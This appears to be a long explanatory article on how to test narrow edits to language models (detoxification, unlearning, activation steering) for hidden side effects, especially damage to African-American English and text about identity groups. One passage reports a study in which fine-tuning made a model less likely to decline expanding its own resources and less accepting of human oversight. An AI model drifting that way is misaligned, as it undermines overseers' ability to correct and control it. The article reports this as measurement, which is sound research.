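# Choosing tests that reveal the side effects of narrow behavioral edits to language models

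## What a narrow edit is, and why a general benchmark can miss its damage

A narrow behavioral edit is a change to a language model meant to alter one behavior and leave everything else as it was. A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) and writes by picking one token after another. Developers edit such models to stop them producing insults, to make a chatbot refuse fewer harmless requests, or to remove knowledge about dangerous pathogens. The behavior the edit is meant to change is called the target behavior, and any unwanted change it causes elsewhere is called a side effect, or collateral damage.

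Detoxification, which tries to stop models from producing toxic text, is the best-studied case. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) found in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* that it made a model worse at predicting African-American English (AAE) and text about minority groups. Human raters noticed little difference in fluency, so their fluency ratings alone would not have revealed this damage.

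Many evaluations go little further than checking fluency or running a broad benchmark, a general test of knowledge or skill that yields one average score. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) reviews 12 earlier methods and benchmarks for one family of edits. Eight included a check of coherence or benchmark performance. Two included a check of behaviors closely related to the target, though one of these checks was only partial. None included a check of whether those related behaviors survive adversarial prompts.

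### The kinds of edit

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples, which changes its weights, the stored numbers that determine its behavior. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, while low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small added matrix. In preference training, people or another model mark which of two answers is better, and fine-tuning then makes the preferred kind more likely.

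Weight editing directly computes a change to selected weights, without full retraining. A standard example is ROME, which changes single facts. According to *Manipulating Transformer-Based Models* (2025), ROME finds a middle layer where the model's representation of a subject carries the fact, then applies a rank-one update (the simplest kind of change to a matrix) so the model produces the new fact.

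Activation steering changes a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes text, without changing its weights. The early method, summarized in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026), runs the model on contrasting prompts, takes the difference between the two sets of activations, and adds that difference, multiplied by a number that sets the edit's strength, while the model generates text.

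Guided decoding acts while the model is selecting its next token, usually by using a second model to favor some continuations over others. PPLM (Plug and Play Language Models) also resembles steering because it uses a small toxicity classifier to push the activations toward less toxic predictions. A penalty keeps the output probabilities close to the original ones.

Welbl and colleagues filtered both training data and outputs. To filter the data, they removed documents with high toxicity scores and trained a new model on the rest, which was 22% of the corpus at the strictest threshold. To filter outputs, they generated up to four continuations and returned the first that a classifier rated as almost certainly harmless, or the least toxic if none qualified.

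These kinds of edit overlap, so an edit's label is a weak guide to what it might break. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one layer of a model as **h′ = Wh + b**, where **h** is the incoming activation, **W** a weight matrix and **b** a fixed offset. Fine-tuning changes **W** and **b**, LoRA adds a small matrix to **W**, and steering adds a vector to **b**. A developer can also build steering permanently into the weights, as in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026).

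### Basic terms

Every measurement is relative to the unedited model, which for a data filter means the model trained on the unfiltered corpus. A probe is a set of inputs with a scoring rule, chosen to detect one kind of collateral damage. Interpretability researchers use the word differently, for a classifier trained on activations.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts a text. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave each token in the text, averaged over all the tokens and measured in nats. Perplexity is the exponential of that average. Suppose a text has three tokens and the unedited model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, which average 1.39. The perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. If an edit halves all three probabilities, the loss rises to 2.08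 and the perplexity to 8. A rise of one nat multiplies perplexity by about 2.7. For scale, the unedited model of Welbl and colleagues had a loss of 2.40 on ordinary web text, which is a perplexity of about 11.

Loss depends only on the probability of the token that occurred, while KL divergence compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token. It is the sum over those tokens of *p* ln(*p*/*q*), where *p* is the unedited model's probability and *q* is the edited model's. The sum is zero when the two models agree exactly, but it can be well above zero even when the loss has not changed. For example, both models might give the token that occurred a probability of one half, while the edit has shifted the other half from "doctor" to "nurse".

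### Three lists to write before testing

An evaluator should first write down what should change, what must not change, and what may change without harm. For example, Goyal and Daumé study an edit that reduces overrefusal, a model's tendency to reject harmless requests that sound dangerous.

- **Should change:** the model's response to someone asking how to make a realistic prop knife for a play.
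- **Must not change:** its refusal of truly harmful requests, including those wrapped in a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards.
- **May change:** perhaps the length and tone of its answers.

The third list matters because almost any edit changes something, and without the list every difference looks like damage. Evaluators need to write the second list before they see the results, because otherwise a bad result is easy to explain away.

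Unlearning, the removal of selected knowledge from a model, shows how that happens. WMDP tests whether a model has lost expert knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, reproduce its published results for an unlearning method called RMU. Accuracy on virology questions from a general exam fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, about the score expected from guessing among four options. WMDP's designers had listed virology among the subjects to retain, so by their criteria the drop is damage. But a developer could just as easily call it thorough unlearning, and Thaker and colleagues point out that when retained questions overlap with the removed topic, effective unlearning should lower some of the scores. Deciding between these interpretations requires a list that separates hazardous virology from ordinary virology, and the list must be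 drawn up beforehand to be trusted.

### How an average hides local damage

If an edit lowers a model's score on one part of a test and doesn't affect the rest, the average score falls by that drop multiplied by the part's share of the test. When that share is small, the average barely changes.

AAE is an extreme case. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) estimated that it makes up 0.07% of the documents in C4, a corpus of 365 million web pages used to train language models. Suppose an edit raises the loss on AAE by one nat per token, which is severe and multiplies perplexity on AAE by 2.7. If AAE's share of tokens matches its share of documents, the average loss on the corpus rises by 0.0007 nats, which takes perplexity from 11.02 to 11.03.

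The 0.07% comes from an automatic dialect classifier and is unreliable. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) reports the same figure for C4, using the same classifier. Three native speakers then checked a sample and found recognizable features of the dialect in 45% of the texts where the classifier was least confident, but in only 23% where it was most confident. Many of the texts without such features were lists of search terms and musicians' names. Unless the classifier also misses a lot of AAE, the true share is lower and the dilution worse. The estimates for the 12 corpora in the study ranged from 0.0009% to 0.18%. Even at the highest share, a one-nat rise in loss on AAE would raise the average loss by less than 0.002 nats.

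The same thing happens with exam scores. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, has roughly 14,000 questions. On a test of that size, a 1% slice has 140 questions. If accuracy on the slice falls by 20 percentage points, 28 more answers are wrong and the total score falls by 0.2 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of such a score, the typical size of its random error, as √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) for accuracy *p* on *n* questions. At 80% accuracy the standard error is 0.34 points, which is larger than the drop in the total score.

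Both models answer the same questions, so comparing them question by question, as Miller recommends, removes much of the noise. If those 28 answers were the only ones to change, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.04 points, and a fall of 0.2 points would stand out clearly. But real edits usually change other answers too. Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, lightly fine-tuned a small open model on medical questions and tested it on four other tasks, where 3.56% of answers went from right to wrong and 3.61% went from wrong to right. At that rate of change on a 14,000-question test, the paired standard error is about 0.23 points, which is too large to reliably detect a 0.2-point fall. Pairing is still worth doing, but even where it makes a 0.2-point loss statistically solid, the overall score doesn't show that the loss is concentrated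 in one place, and most developers would accept a loss of that size.

Published results show the pattern at larger sizes. In the RMU results, virology fell by 26.5 points while the overall MMLU score went from 58.1% to 57.1%. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned a model on subtly harmful medical advice and tested seven traits. The overall score fell by 2.6 points, within the noise. But the rate at which the model declined options that would expand its own resources or reach fell by about 18 points, and its acceptance of human oversight fell by about 16, though the second result was borderline. Traits selected because they moved the most tend to look worse than they are, so Kaplan reran the test with new questions. The first drop shrank to 12 points but remained clear. The oversight result did not replicate in the model's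 default mode, in which it reasons before answering.

Gains can also cancel losses. In the experiment by Cho and colleagues, the net change was only +0.05 points, although about one answer in 28 changed from right to wrong. *CFA* (2026) reports the same effect across whole benchmarks. Of 68 training runs on models that handle images and text, 20 had an average loss of less than 5%, or even a gain, but lost more than 20% on their worst benchmark. One run gained 2.0% on average and lost 44.6% on its worst benchmark. A simple fix is to count right-to-wrong and wrong-to-right flips separately, as *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) does. That paper also subtracts the flips that lucky guesses would produce, since a model that guessed right before the edit and wrong after it has not lost any knowledge.

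### Three reasons for a miss

Besides dilution, a broad benchmark can miss damage because it includes none of the affected inputs or because its scoring cannot detect what changed.

Such absences are common because broad benchmarks draw on a narrow range of sources. Deas and colleagues note that MMLU draws on academic exams and HellaSwag on video captions. Neither source is likely to contain AAE, so adding more exam questions would not reveal damage to it. Thaker and colleagues demonstrated the problem by replacing one wrong answer option in ordinary MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that appears often in the text used for the unlearning. They left the correct answer unchanged. The RMU model's accuracy fell by 28% across the exam, to near the level of guessing, while the unedited model generally did slightly better than before. On the standard version of the exam, the RMU model had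 lost one point. That version contained almost no questions that mixed a harmless subject with a term from the forgotten one, though real users could easily write them.

Even with the right inputs, a test's scoring can miss damage. Welbl and colleagues prove that an output filter can reject most passages about a particular group and still raise the loss per token only slightly on long texts, so a small rise in loss is no evidence that the filter is fair. According to *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026), a test that reads only a single "yes" or "no" token can also miss differences in how two models explain, hedge or justify the same answer.

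The remedy depends on which of these has happened. If the test lacks the affected inputs, they need to be added. If the test includes them but the overall score dilutes their results, they only need to be scored separately. If the scoring misses the damage, the test needs a different measure, and more data will not help.

### What broad benchmarks are still good for

Broad benchmarks do detect the general breakdown that strong edits often cause. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) reports that a common steering method, when strong enough to work 30–40% of the time on one model, lowered that model's benchmark performance by 10–20%. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one way of steering a large model toward honesty lowered its MMLU score by 16 points because the method also intervened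 on neutral text that needed no correction. The weight edit in *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (2026) also lowered MMLU scores, by 3.4 points on average across five models and by 8.4 points on the worst affected, Llama-3.1-8B.

A broad benchmark is a sensible tool for setting edit strength. Xu and colleagues varied the strength of fine-tuning, LoRA and steering, and found that all three affected the model's ability to produce coherent, on-topic text in much the same way. That ability was highest near zero strength and declined as the edit grew stronger in either direction. Running a benchmark at several strengths shows roughly where the decline begins, and an edit that fails the benchmark needs no further testing.

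A pass on a general benchmark is much weaker evidence than a failure. Nguyen and colleagues found a very strong negative correlation between accuracy and their own measure of collateral damage, beyond −0.9 on each of six benchmarks. Their measure is an average, the expected squared change over all the non-target directions in the model's activations, so the correlation shows that disturbing many directions lowers benchmark scores. It doesn't establish that accuracy is a good proxy for side effects in general, because an edit may do its damage in one or two directions that the benchmark's questions hardly use.

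## What detoxification did to dialect and to text about identity groups

Most of the direct evidence that detoxification harms some kinds of text more than others comes from two 2021 papers. Both used models that were small by 2026 standards and had not been trained as assistants, so their numbers are a poor guide to the size of the effect in current models. Their tests still matter because the later detoxification papers described below did not repeat them.

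### Four ways of detoxifying GPT-2

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2 medium, a model OpenAI released in 2019. (This is a different team from the Xu and colleagues of *Why Steering Works*.) All four methods relied on Civil Comments, a public collection of online comments that people had labeled as toxic or not, for examples of what to avoid. The team left out comments that between 10% and 50% of labelers had called toxic, because labelers disagreed about them.

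- DAPT, or domain-adaptive pretraining, fine-tunes the model on nontoxic comments in the hope that it will forget toxic language.
- PPLM is the classifier-guided method from the previous section.
- GeDi combines the model's next-token probabilities with those of a second, smaller model trained on nontoxic text. A setting called ω controls the strength.
- Output filtering generates ten continuations and returns the one that PPLM's classifier rates least toxic.

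The main test measured perplexity on two sets of tweets. The first paired tweets in AAE with equivalents in White-Aligned English (WAE), the label these studies use for the comparison dialect. Since both tweets in a pair have the same content, a difference in perplexity between them mostly reflects dialect. The second set contained 1,000 random tweets with at least one of 26 identity words, such as "gay", "latina" or "Muslim". The team removed toxic tweets using Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier trained on online comments.

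Perplexity rose sharply on toxic tweets, as intended. It also rose on nontoxic WAE tweets, and much more on AAE tweets and identity mentions. Under PPLM, for example, it rose by a factor of 2.1 on nontoxic WAE and 4.3 on identity mentions, which correspond to increases in loss of 0.74 and 1.46 nats per token. The difference of 0.72 nats per token is the differential damage, or how much more an edit harms one kind of text than a comparison kind. This estimate is rough because the identity tweets are not rewrites of the WAE tweets and may differ from them in other ways.

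The gap grew with edit strength for every method that Xu and colleagues could test this way. Before any edit, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on AAE as on WAE. In their example, which uses GeDi, raising ω increased that ratio to almost 400, about 130 times its starting value.

The rise in perplexity to 400 is good evidence that stronger edits hurt performance on AAE more, but weak evidence of how much worse the model's writing would look to a reader. Perplexity becomes very large when a model gives almost no probability to even a few of the words that occur, and GeDi does this readily. At its default ω of 30, perplexities were nearly infinite, so the team used 0.3 for its main comparison.

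Xu and colleagues took 50 tweets in African-American English (AAE) and 50 in White-Aligned English (WAE), and used the first half of each as a prompt for the models to continue for 30 tokens. Crowdworkers saw one continuation from the unedited model and one from a randomly chosen detoxified model. They picked which was less toxic, which was more fluent, which was more on-topic and which was closer in style to the prompt. Three workers judged each pair.

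All four methods reduced toxicity, but they usually also reduced quality. More than 80% of workers found GeDi less topical than the unedited model, and workers rated every method except DAPT less fluent. The detoxified models did even worse on AAE prompts on all three quality measures, most of all on topicality. Workers preferred GeDi's continuation for topicality half as often on AAE prompts as on WAE prompts. Given a pair of prompts about confronting a man who was disrespecting a woman, GeDi continued the WAE version with "so I said that she shouldn't wear" and the AAE version with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u".

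The sample is small. If each prompt was used in only one comparison, each method had about a dozen prompts per dialect, too few to rank the methods. The pattern's consistency across methods and measures is more convincing than any single number. The workers may also have been unfamiliar with AAE, but they compared two continuations of the same prompt, so this should mostly have added noise.

### Filtering the training data of a larger model

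Welbl and colleagues tested a different kind of edit on a larger model and on more groups. Their standard model had 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on C4. For their three filtered models, they removed every document with a Perspective score above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, which left 85%, 57% and 22% of the corpus, respectively.

All three thresholds are strict. A Perspective score estimates the probability that readers would find a text toxic, and Welbl and colleagues give 0.7 to 0.9 as the advisable range for moderating comments. The strictest filter discarded 78% of C4, but only 0.6% of the corpus's documents score 0.5 or higher, so almost everything it discarded was more likely harmless than toxic by the classifier's estimate.

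To find out which kinds of text the filtered models predicted less well, the team computed each model's loss on several sets of texts and subtracted the standard model's loss on the same texts. Two of the sets came from BOLD, a collection of Wikipedia sentences about demographic groups. One had 3,204 sentences about male and female actors, and the other had 7,657 about European, African, Asian and Hispanic Americans. For dialect, the team sampled 10,000 tweets that an automatic method had assigned to AAE or WAE with a probability above 0.8. Unlike the tweets in the GPT-2 study, these were not matched pairs.

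Filtering raised the loss on every set. The loss rose more for female actors than for male actors, more for the minority ethnic groups than for European Americans, and more for AAE than for WAE.

An evaluator who tested only the groups that the unedited model handled badly would have missed two of these effects. Before filtering, the model predicted sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412, and the filter created a gap between them. Among the ethnic groups, the unedited model had its lowest loss on text about Hispanic Americans (3.46, against 3.68 for European Americans), but filtering raised the loss on that text the most.

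The smaller size of the filtered training sets is unlikely to explain the harm, although shrinking a corpus might affect rare kinds of text first. Every model trained for 300,000 steps on batches of 256 sequences, about 77 million sequences in all, and the strictest filter left 78 million documents. Even the model trained on those documents probably repeated little of its data, and Welbl and colleagues saw no sign of overfitting. Their experiments don't settle the question, because they compared the filtered models with a smaller model trained on all of C4 rather than with one trained on a random 22% of it.

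In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and tested the filtering strategies they found. The filters reduced harmful content but also made vulnerable groups more underrepresented in the data. This supports the idea that the choice of documents matters, and in particular the first half of the explanation, that the filters remove text about these groups. The loss measurements of Welbl and colleagues support the second half.

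### What the 30.2% figure means

Welbl and colleagues had the models continue prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of web sentences for testing toxicity, and collected the outputs that Perspective scored above 0.5. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the standard model's flagged outputs, compared with 0.7% of all its outputs. It appeared in 30.2% of the flagged outputs from the model with the strictest filter. Between the same two models, the share of flagged outputs containing "muslim" rose from 3.9% to 11.7%.

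The 30.2% is a share of flagged outputs, so it does not mean that the filtered model wrote about gay people more often. Filtering made toxic outputs much rarer, so harmless outputs that the classifier misjudges became a larger share of those flagged. One of the researchers read 50 of the flagged continuations and judged 32% harmless, 34% unclear and 34% toxic. That is one person's reading of a small sample, but the larger human evaluation is consistent with it. Among outputs scoring above 0.75, raters found far fewer to be toxic than the scores implied, and the gap widened with stronger edits. After the strongest edits, most of the high-scoring outputs were not toxic.

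So the figure is mainly evidence about how well the toxicity score measures toxicity. Early in detoxification, a falling score means less toxic text. Later, a developer who keeps pushing the score down may be teaching the model to avoid the word "gay", and the lower score will look like further progress.

### Where general measures stayed flat

Some of the usual checks that Welbl and colleagues ran did reveal problems, so the case for special probes is weaker than it would be if none had. In the table, low-toxicity text means C4 documents with a Perspective score below 0.1, and high-toxicity text means those with a score of 0.5 or above. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage using its wider context. The final column is the average human score, from 0 to 1, for whether an output matched its prompt in topic and style.

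| Model | Loss, low-toxicity text | Loss, high-toxicity text | Loss, Wikipedia articles | LAMBADA accuracy | Consistency, human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 1.4B parameters | 2.30 | 2.62 | 2.87 | 50.1% | 0.92 |
| Filtered at 0.2 | 2.33 | 3.16 | 2.93 | 48.5% | 0.92 |
| Filtered at 0.1 | 2.32 | 3.28 | 2.97 | 43.9% | 0.91 |
| Filtered at 0.05 | 2.47 | 3.52 | 3.14 | 34.9% | 0.90 |
| Unfiltered, 417M parameters | 2.55 | 2.91 | 3.19 | 41.9% | – |

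Human ratings changed little at any strength of detoxification. Across all the methods and combinations, scores for grammar and comprehensibility stayed within 0.01 of the standard model's, and consistency stayed within 0.04. The largest change was PPLM's rise in consistency from 0.92 to 0.96, which overstates the method's consistency because the team discarded its most repetitive outputs before showing the rest to raters. The largest fall in consistency was 0.03, for the strictest data filter combined with an output filter.

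Loss on low-toxicity text also rose by at most 0.03 nats under the two milder filters. Under the strictest filter, it rose by 0.17 nats, which multiplies perplexity by about 1.2, and loss on Wikipedia articles rose by 0.27 nats.

LAMBADA accuracy showed the damage more clearly. It fell by 1.6 points under the mildest filter and by 6.2 and 15.2 points under the stricter ones. The most heavily filtered model scored 7 points below an unfiltered model less than a third of its size. Any developer who ran LAMBADA would have known that the strictest filter had done serious harm, but not that the harm was greater for text about women or text in AAE.

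The premise therefore holds for human quality ratings at every strength, for loss on low-toxicity text at thresholds of 0.2 and 0.1, and for LAMBADA only at 0.2. The GPT-2 experiments show unequal damage, but they don't support the premise, because PPLM doubled perplexity even on nontoxic WAE tweets and an ordinary check of perplexity on tweets would have detected that.

Two differences between the rating tasks may explain why the crowdworkers in the GPT-2 study noticed a loss of quality and Welbl and colleagues' raters did not. First, the crowdworkers chose between two outputs, which makes small differences visible. Welbl and colleagues had raters judge each output by itself as good, somewhat good or bad, and the standard model already scored 0.98 on two of the three questions. Second, half of the prompts in the GPT-2 study were tweets in AAE, while Welbl and colleagues' quality ratings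 used RealToxicityPrompts. Welbl and colleagues see a drawback in comparing outputs to measure toxicity, since raters can give weight to minor differences between harmless outputs.

### Is it damage?

One objection to the conclusion is that the methods in the GPT-2 study learned from comments but were tested on tweets. Xu and colleagues concede that this difference in genre probably explains part of the rise in perplexity on WAE. It can't easily explain the extra rise on AAE, because those texts are tweets too. Genre and dialect might still interact, since AAE tweets could be further from news-site comments than WAE tweets are. The gender results from Welbl and colleagues don't have this problem, because both sets of sentences came from Wikipedia and the edit involved no training on comments.

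The standard model in the data-filtering study already did worse on AAE tweets than on WAE tweets, with losses of 5.53 and 4.77, or perplexities of about 250 and 120. An evaluator who looked only at the filtered model would blame the filter for a gap that mostly existed before. Subtracting the standard model's loss on the same texts removes that part of the gap. However, C4's creators had already removed pages containing words from a list of insults, slurs and vulgar terms, which also excluded harmless uses of those words. The standard model was therefore trained on filtered data too, and comparing against it cannot reveal the side effects of that earlier filter.

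The weakness on AAE persists in newer models. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six models on contexts written in AAE, and all six preferred continuations in standard English. After the line "But I ain't doing no dishes", for instance, five of the six preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room".

*SLAyiNG* (2025), which introduces a dataset of queer slang, suggests that quality filters may also make models worse at handling such slang. It examined a one-billion-parameter model trained on the Dolma corpus. For each slang term, it compared how well the model predicted sentences containing the term with the scores Dolma's filters gave those sentences. The model did worse on terms that the quality filter rated low, but toxicity scores had no significant correlation with its performance. A correlation across terms in one corpus cannot overturn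 the results of an experiment that varied the toxicity threshold directly. But developers usually apply several filters together, so one who finds that a model handles queer slang badly needs a comparison model that skipped only detoxification to tell whether that step was responsible.

The hardest question is how much of the dialect gap is intended. A detoxified model is supposed to become worse at predicting toxic tweets, and some tweets in AAE are toxic. In the data-filtering study, 27.9% of AAE tweets had a Perspective score above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of WAE tweets. This difference alone would produce some of the gap. On C4, the strictest filter raised loss by 0.90 nats on high-toxicity documents and by 0.17 on low-toxicity ones. If tweets behaved the same way, the extra 12.5 percentage points of high-scoring tweets would make loss rise about 0.09 nats more on AAE than on WAE, even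 if dialect had no separate effect. Not all of that extra rise would be intended, because toxicity classifiers tend to overrate the toxicity of AAE. The GPT-2 study largely avoids the problem by testing only tweets that Perspective scored as nontoxic.

Reclaimed slurs are words that some members of a group use among themselves but that would be offensive from anyone else. Welbl and colleagues argue that a language model has no identity and so should not generate such words, though they accept that some applications are exceptions. By that standard, a model that has become worse at predicting tweets with reclaimed slurs is working as intended.

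This argument covers what a model writes, but a model must also understand what people write to it. Xu and colleagues warn that speakers of AAE might have to switch to WAE to get good service. Loss measures only next-token prediction, so it does not separate the two abilities. Their topicality ratings come closer to separating them, because a model that changes the subject after an AAE prompt has failed its user, whichever dialect it should reply in. "Produces slurs" belongs on an evaluator's list of behaviors that should change, and "follows a request written in AAE" on the list of those that must not. Whether the model may stop replying in AAE depends on the product, and the developer should decide that before testing.

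There is less room for disagreement about text that mentions identity groups, because it is hard to think of a reason to want a model that is worse at harmless tweets containing "Muslim" or at Wikipedia sentences about actresses. Xu and colleagues cite Microsoft's chatbot Zo, which could discuss Christianity but not Islam.

When Welbl and colleagues used AAE and WAE tweets as prompts, the standard model produced at least one continuation that an automatic classifier rated toxic for 72% of AAE prompts and 59% of WAE prompts. After the strictest filtering, the figures were 22% and 14%. But human raters, judging 100 samples per setting, found almost no difference between the dialects. Their average toxicity scores for the standard model were 0.11 on AAE and 0.10 on WAE, and for the filtered model 0.02 and 0.04.

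These ratings do undercut the claim that the models' own output was much more toxic after AAE prompts. But they don't measure whether the filter made the model worse at AAE, because a continuation can be polite and still miss the point of the prompt. They are also imprecise. The standard model's scores have standard errors of 0.04 and 0.02, so they are compatible with a true difference of nearly 0.1 between the dialects. The same data suggest a benefit that a fair assessment should count, since toxicity after AAE prompts fell from 0.11 to 0.02, a change of a little under two standard errors.

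A later result suggests that safety training can even help. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) compared Meta's ordinary Llama 3.1 8B with an "uncensored" version whose safeguards others had removed. On questions in AAE, accuracy differed by only 1%, but the uncensored model's answers scored 11% higher on a standard formula for reading ease. The paper takes this as a sign that safeguards restrain a tendency to simplify answers for speakers of AAE. But this comparison covers only answers to AAE questions, so the uncensored model may write more simply for everyone. Safeguards on a chat model are also a much broader intervention than a toxicity filter. Still, the result is a reason to test for changes in both directions.

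### What newer detoxification papers test

Detoxification methods have changed a great deal since 2021. Many now edit a model's weights directly or steer its activations, and they often do less harm on general measures. But general measures are least useful for detecting damage to one group when the overall harm is small.

Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, used preference training on pairs of toxic and nontoxic continuations until a classifier could no longer tell apart the model's internal representations of the two. A KL penalty kept the model's predictions on the nontoxic continuations close to the original ones. On GPT-2 Small, the average toxicity score on RealToxicityPrompts fell from 0.51 to 0.19, while perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 28.0 to 28.2. On the larger Gemma-2B, MMLU accuracy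 was 41.8% before and 42.2% after. These general measures barely changed, but the main experiments included no test of dialect or identity mentions.

Benchmark scores can hold steady even when a model's output has become incoherent. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (Goyal, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into many separate features, to find features linked to profanity and insults, and then steered two models away from them. On GPT-2 Small, a language model acting as judge rated nearly all outputs incoherent at steering strengths of 1.5 or more. Yet at a strength of 2.5, scores on seven standard benchmarks hardly changed, and the largest drop was about 6%. The researchers conclude that the model kept its knowledge but struggled to choose replacement words. Another possibility is that such a small model scored too low to begin with for its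 scores to fall much. Sepahvand and colleagues ran MMLU only on Gemma-2B because smaller models score close to chance.

Goyal and colleagues also ran a test unusually close to the target behavior. They asked an instruction-tuned model about the history of swear words and why slurs are harmful, and read the answers themselves. The steered model retained this knowledge, although it censored or garbled some of the words. The test is informal, but it checks knowledge that a toxicity edit could plausibly damage.

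A model can also appear detoxified because its output has become incoherent. In *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined weight edits that train a model to refuse harmful requests. Some edited models answered with strings such as "Car. Car. Car." Safety classifiers generally accept such answers as safe, so the researchers added a detector for extreme repetition. They call this false success pseudo-detoxification, and found that stronger edits tended to both lower measured toxicity and increase repetition. They tested whether the edits work in each of nine languages, but included no dialects of English.

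Some evaluations exclude the texts that might reveal a problem. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) traces toxic behavior to tokens in the training data and penalizes the model for predicting them. In one model, Pythia-1B, this raised perplexity on web text from 18.7 to 22.2 and lowered LAMBADA accuracy from 50.9% to 46.4%. But both of these general tests used only examples that a toxicity classifier had scored below 0.25. If that classifier overrates the toxicity of AAE as Perspective does, this cutoff would have excluded much of the AAE in the test data. AAE tweets in the 2021 data-filtering study had an average Perspective score of 0.36. *IF-GUIDE* also includes BOLD, the dataset used to measure the loss gaps for gender and ethnicity, but only to check whether the outputs were toxic.

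The same thing happens with identity groups in *UniDetox* (Lu, Isonuma and colleagues, 2025), which trains models on synthetic text designed to counteract toxicity. The test prompts mention many social groups, and the score depends on how toxic the continuations are, so a model that changed the subject whenever a prompt mentioned a group would score very well. Lu and colleagues also measured the fluency and diversity of the outputs and ran MMLU, but none of these measures would single out that failure.

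*GloSS over Toxicity* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that finds directions in a model's activations corresponding to toxic words and removes them from the model's weights. To check what each direction meant, the researchers listed the words closest to it. Most were obscenities, but the list for one direction in GPT-J also included "males" and "Females", and the list for one in OPT included "Male" and "female". Removing these directions might therefore affect ordinary writing about men and women. The only test for side effects was perplexity on Wikipedia text, which rose from 29.7 to 32.3 for GPT-2 Medium and from 13.2 to 14.5 for GPT-J.

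The table lists the side-effect tests in the main experiments of these six papers.

| Paper | Kind of edit | Tests for side effects | Dialect of English | Identity mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | Weight editing | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | No | No |
| Dong and colleagues | Weight editing | Repetition | No | No |
| Goyal and colleagues | Steering with sparse autoencoders | Judged fluency, seven benchmarks, questions about slurs | No | Only in questions about slurs |
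| Sepahvand and colleagues | Preference training | Perplexity and word overlap on Wikipedia text, perplexity on nontoxic continuations, MMLU | No | No |
| *IF-GUIDE* | Penalty during training | Perplexity on web text, LAMBADA | No | Only as prompts for measuring toxicity |
| Lu and colleagues | Fine-tuning on synthetic text | Perplexity and diversity of outputs, MMLU | No | Only as prompts for measuring toxicity |

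Other papers also commonly use general measures. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) checks reasoning and general knowledge after subtracting a "toxic" component from a model's weights. *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026) reports perplexity alongside toxicity at several edit strengths. *GAPS* (2026), a steering method, uses perplexity on Wikipedia sentences and a version of MMLU that averages the probability the model gives to the correct option instead of counting correct answers. This scoring can reveal a general decline before any answers change, but it adds no AAE to the test.

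None of the six papers in the table shows that its edit harms AAE or text about identity groups, and none rules it out. Checking would take little work. Comparing perplexity on paired AAE and WAE tweets requires only one pass of each model over a few thousand short texts, without human raters or generated text. For text about identity groups, BOLD provides ready-made sentences about gender and ethnicity.

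## Deriving probes from the labels, classifier or reward behind the edit

An evaluator could have predicted the damage to AAE and identity mentions before anyone detoxified GPT-2. Every edit depends on an edit signal, such as human labels, a classifier, a reward model or pairs of examples, which determines what the edit suppresses or promotes. If the signal wrongly penalizes some kind of harmless text, the edit will tend to suppress that text along with its target. By 2019, researchers had found such errors in toxicity data for AAE and for words like "gay".

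Xu and colleagues explain how labeling errors affect each of their four methods. If labelers have marked harmless AAE as toxic, DAPT's nontoxic comments include less AAE and the model forgets some of it. In the other three methods, a classifier or second model learns from the same labels and then steers the output away from harmless AAE too. Because all four methods use the same data and harm the same kinds of text, the team blames the data rather than any one technique. This is a reasonable inference, but they didn't test it by repeating an edit with corrected labels.

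### How toxicity labels went wrong

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied two sets of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets labeled by crowdworkers. They used an automatic detector to estimate the probability that each tweet was in African American English (AAE). This probability had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller set and about 0.35 with "abusive" in the larger one.

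They then trained a classifier on each set. The one trained on the smaller set flagged 46.3% of inoffensive AAE tweets as offensive, but only 9.0% of inoffensive White-aligned tweets. This gap did not show up in its accuracy, which was higher on AAE tweets (94.3%) than on White-aligned tweets (87.5%), probably because labelers had marked most of the AAE tweets as offensive and the classifier predicted the same label.

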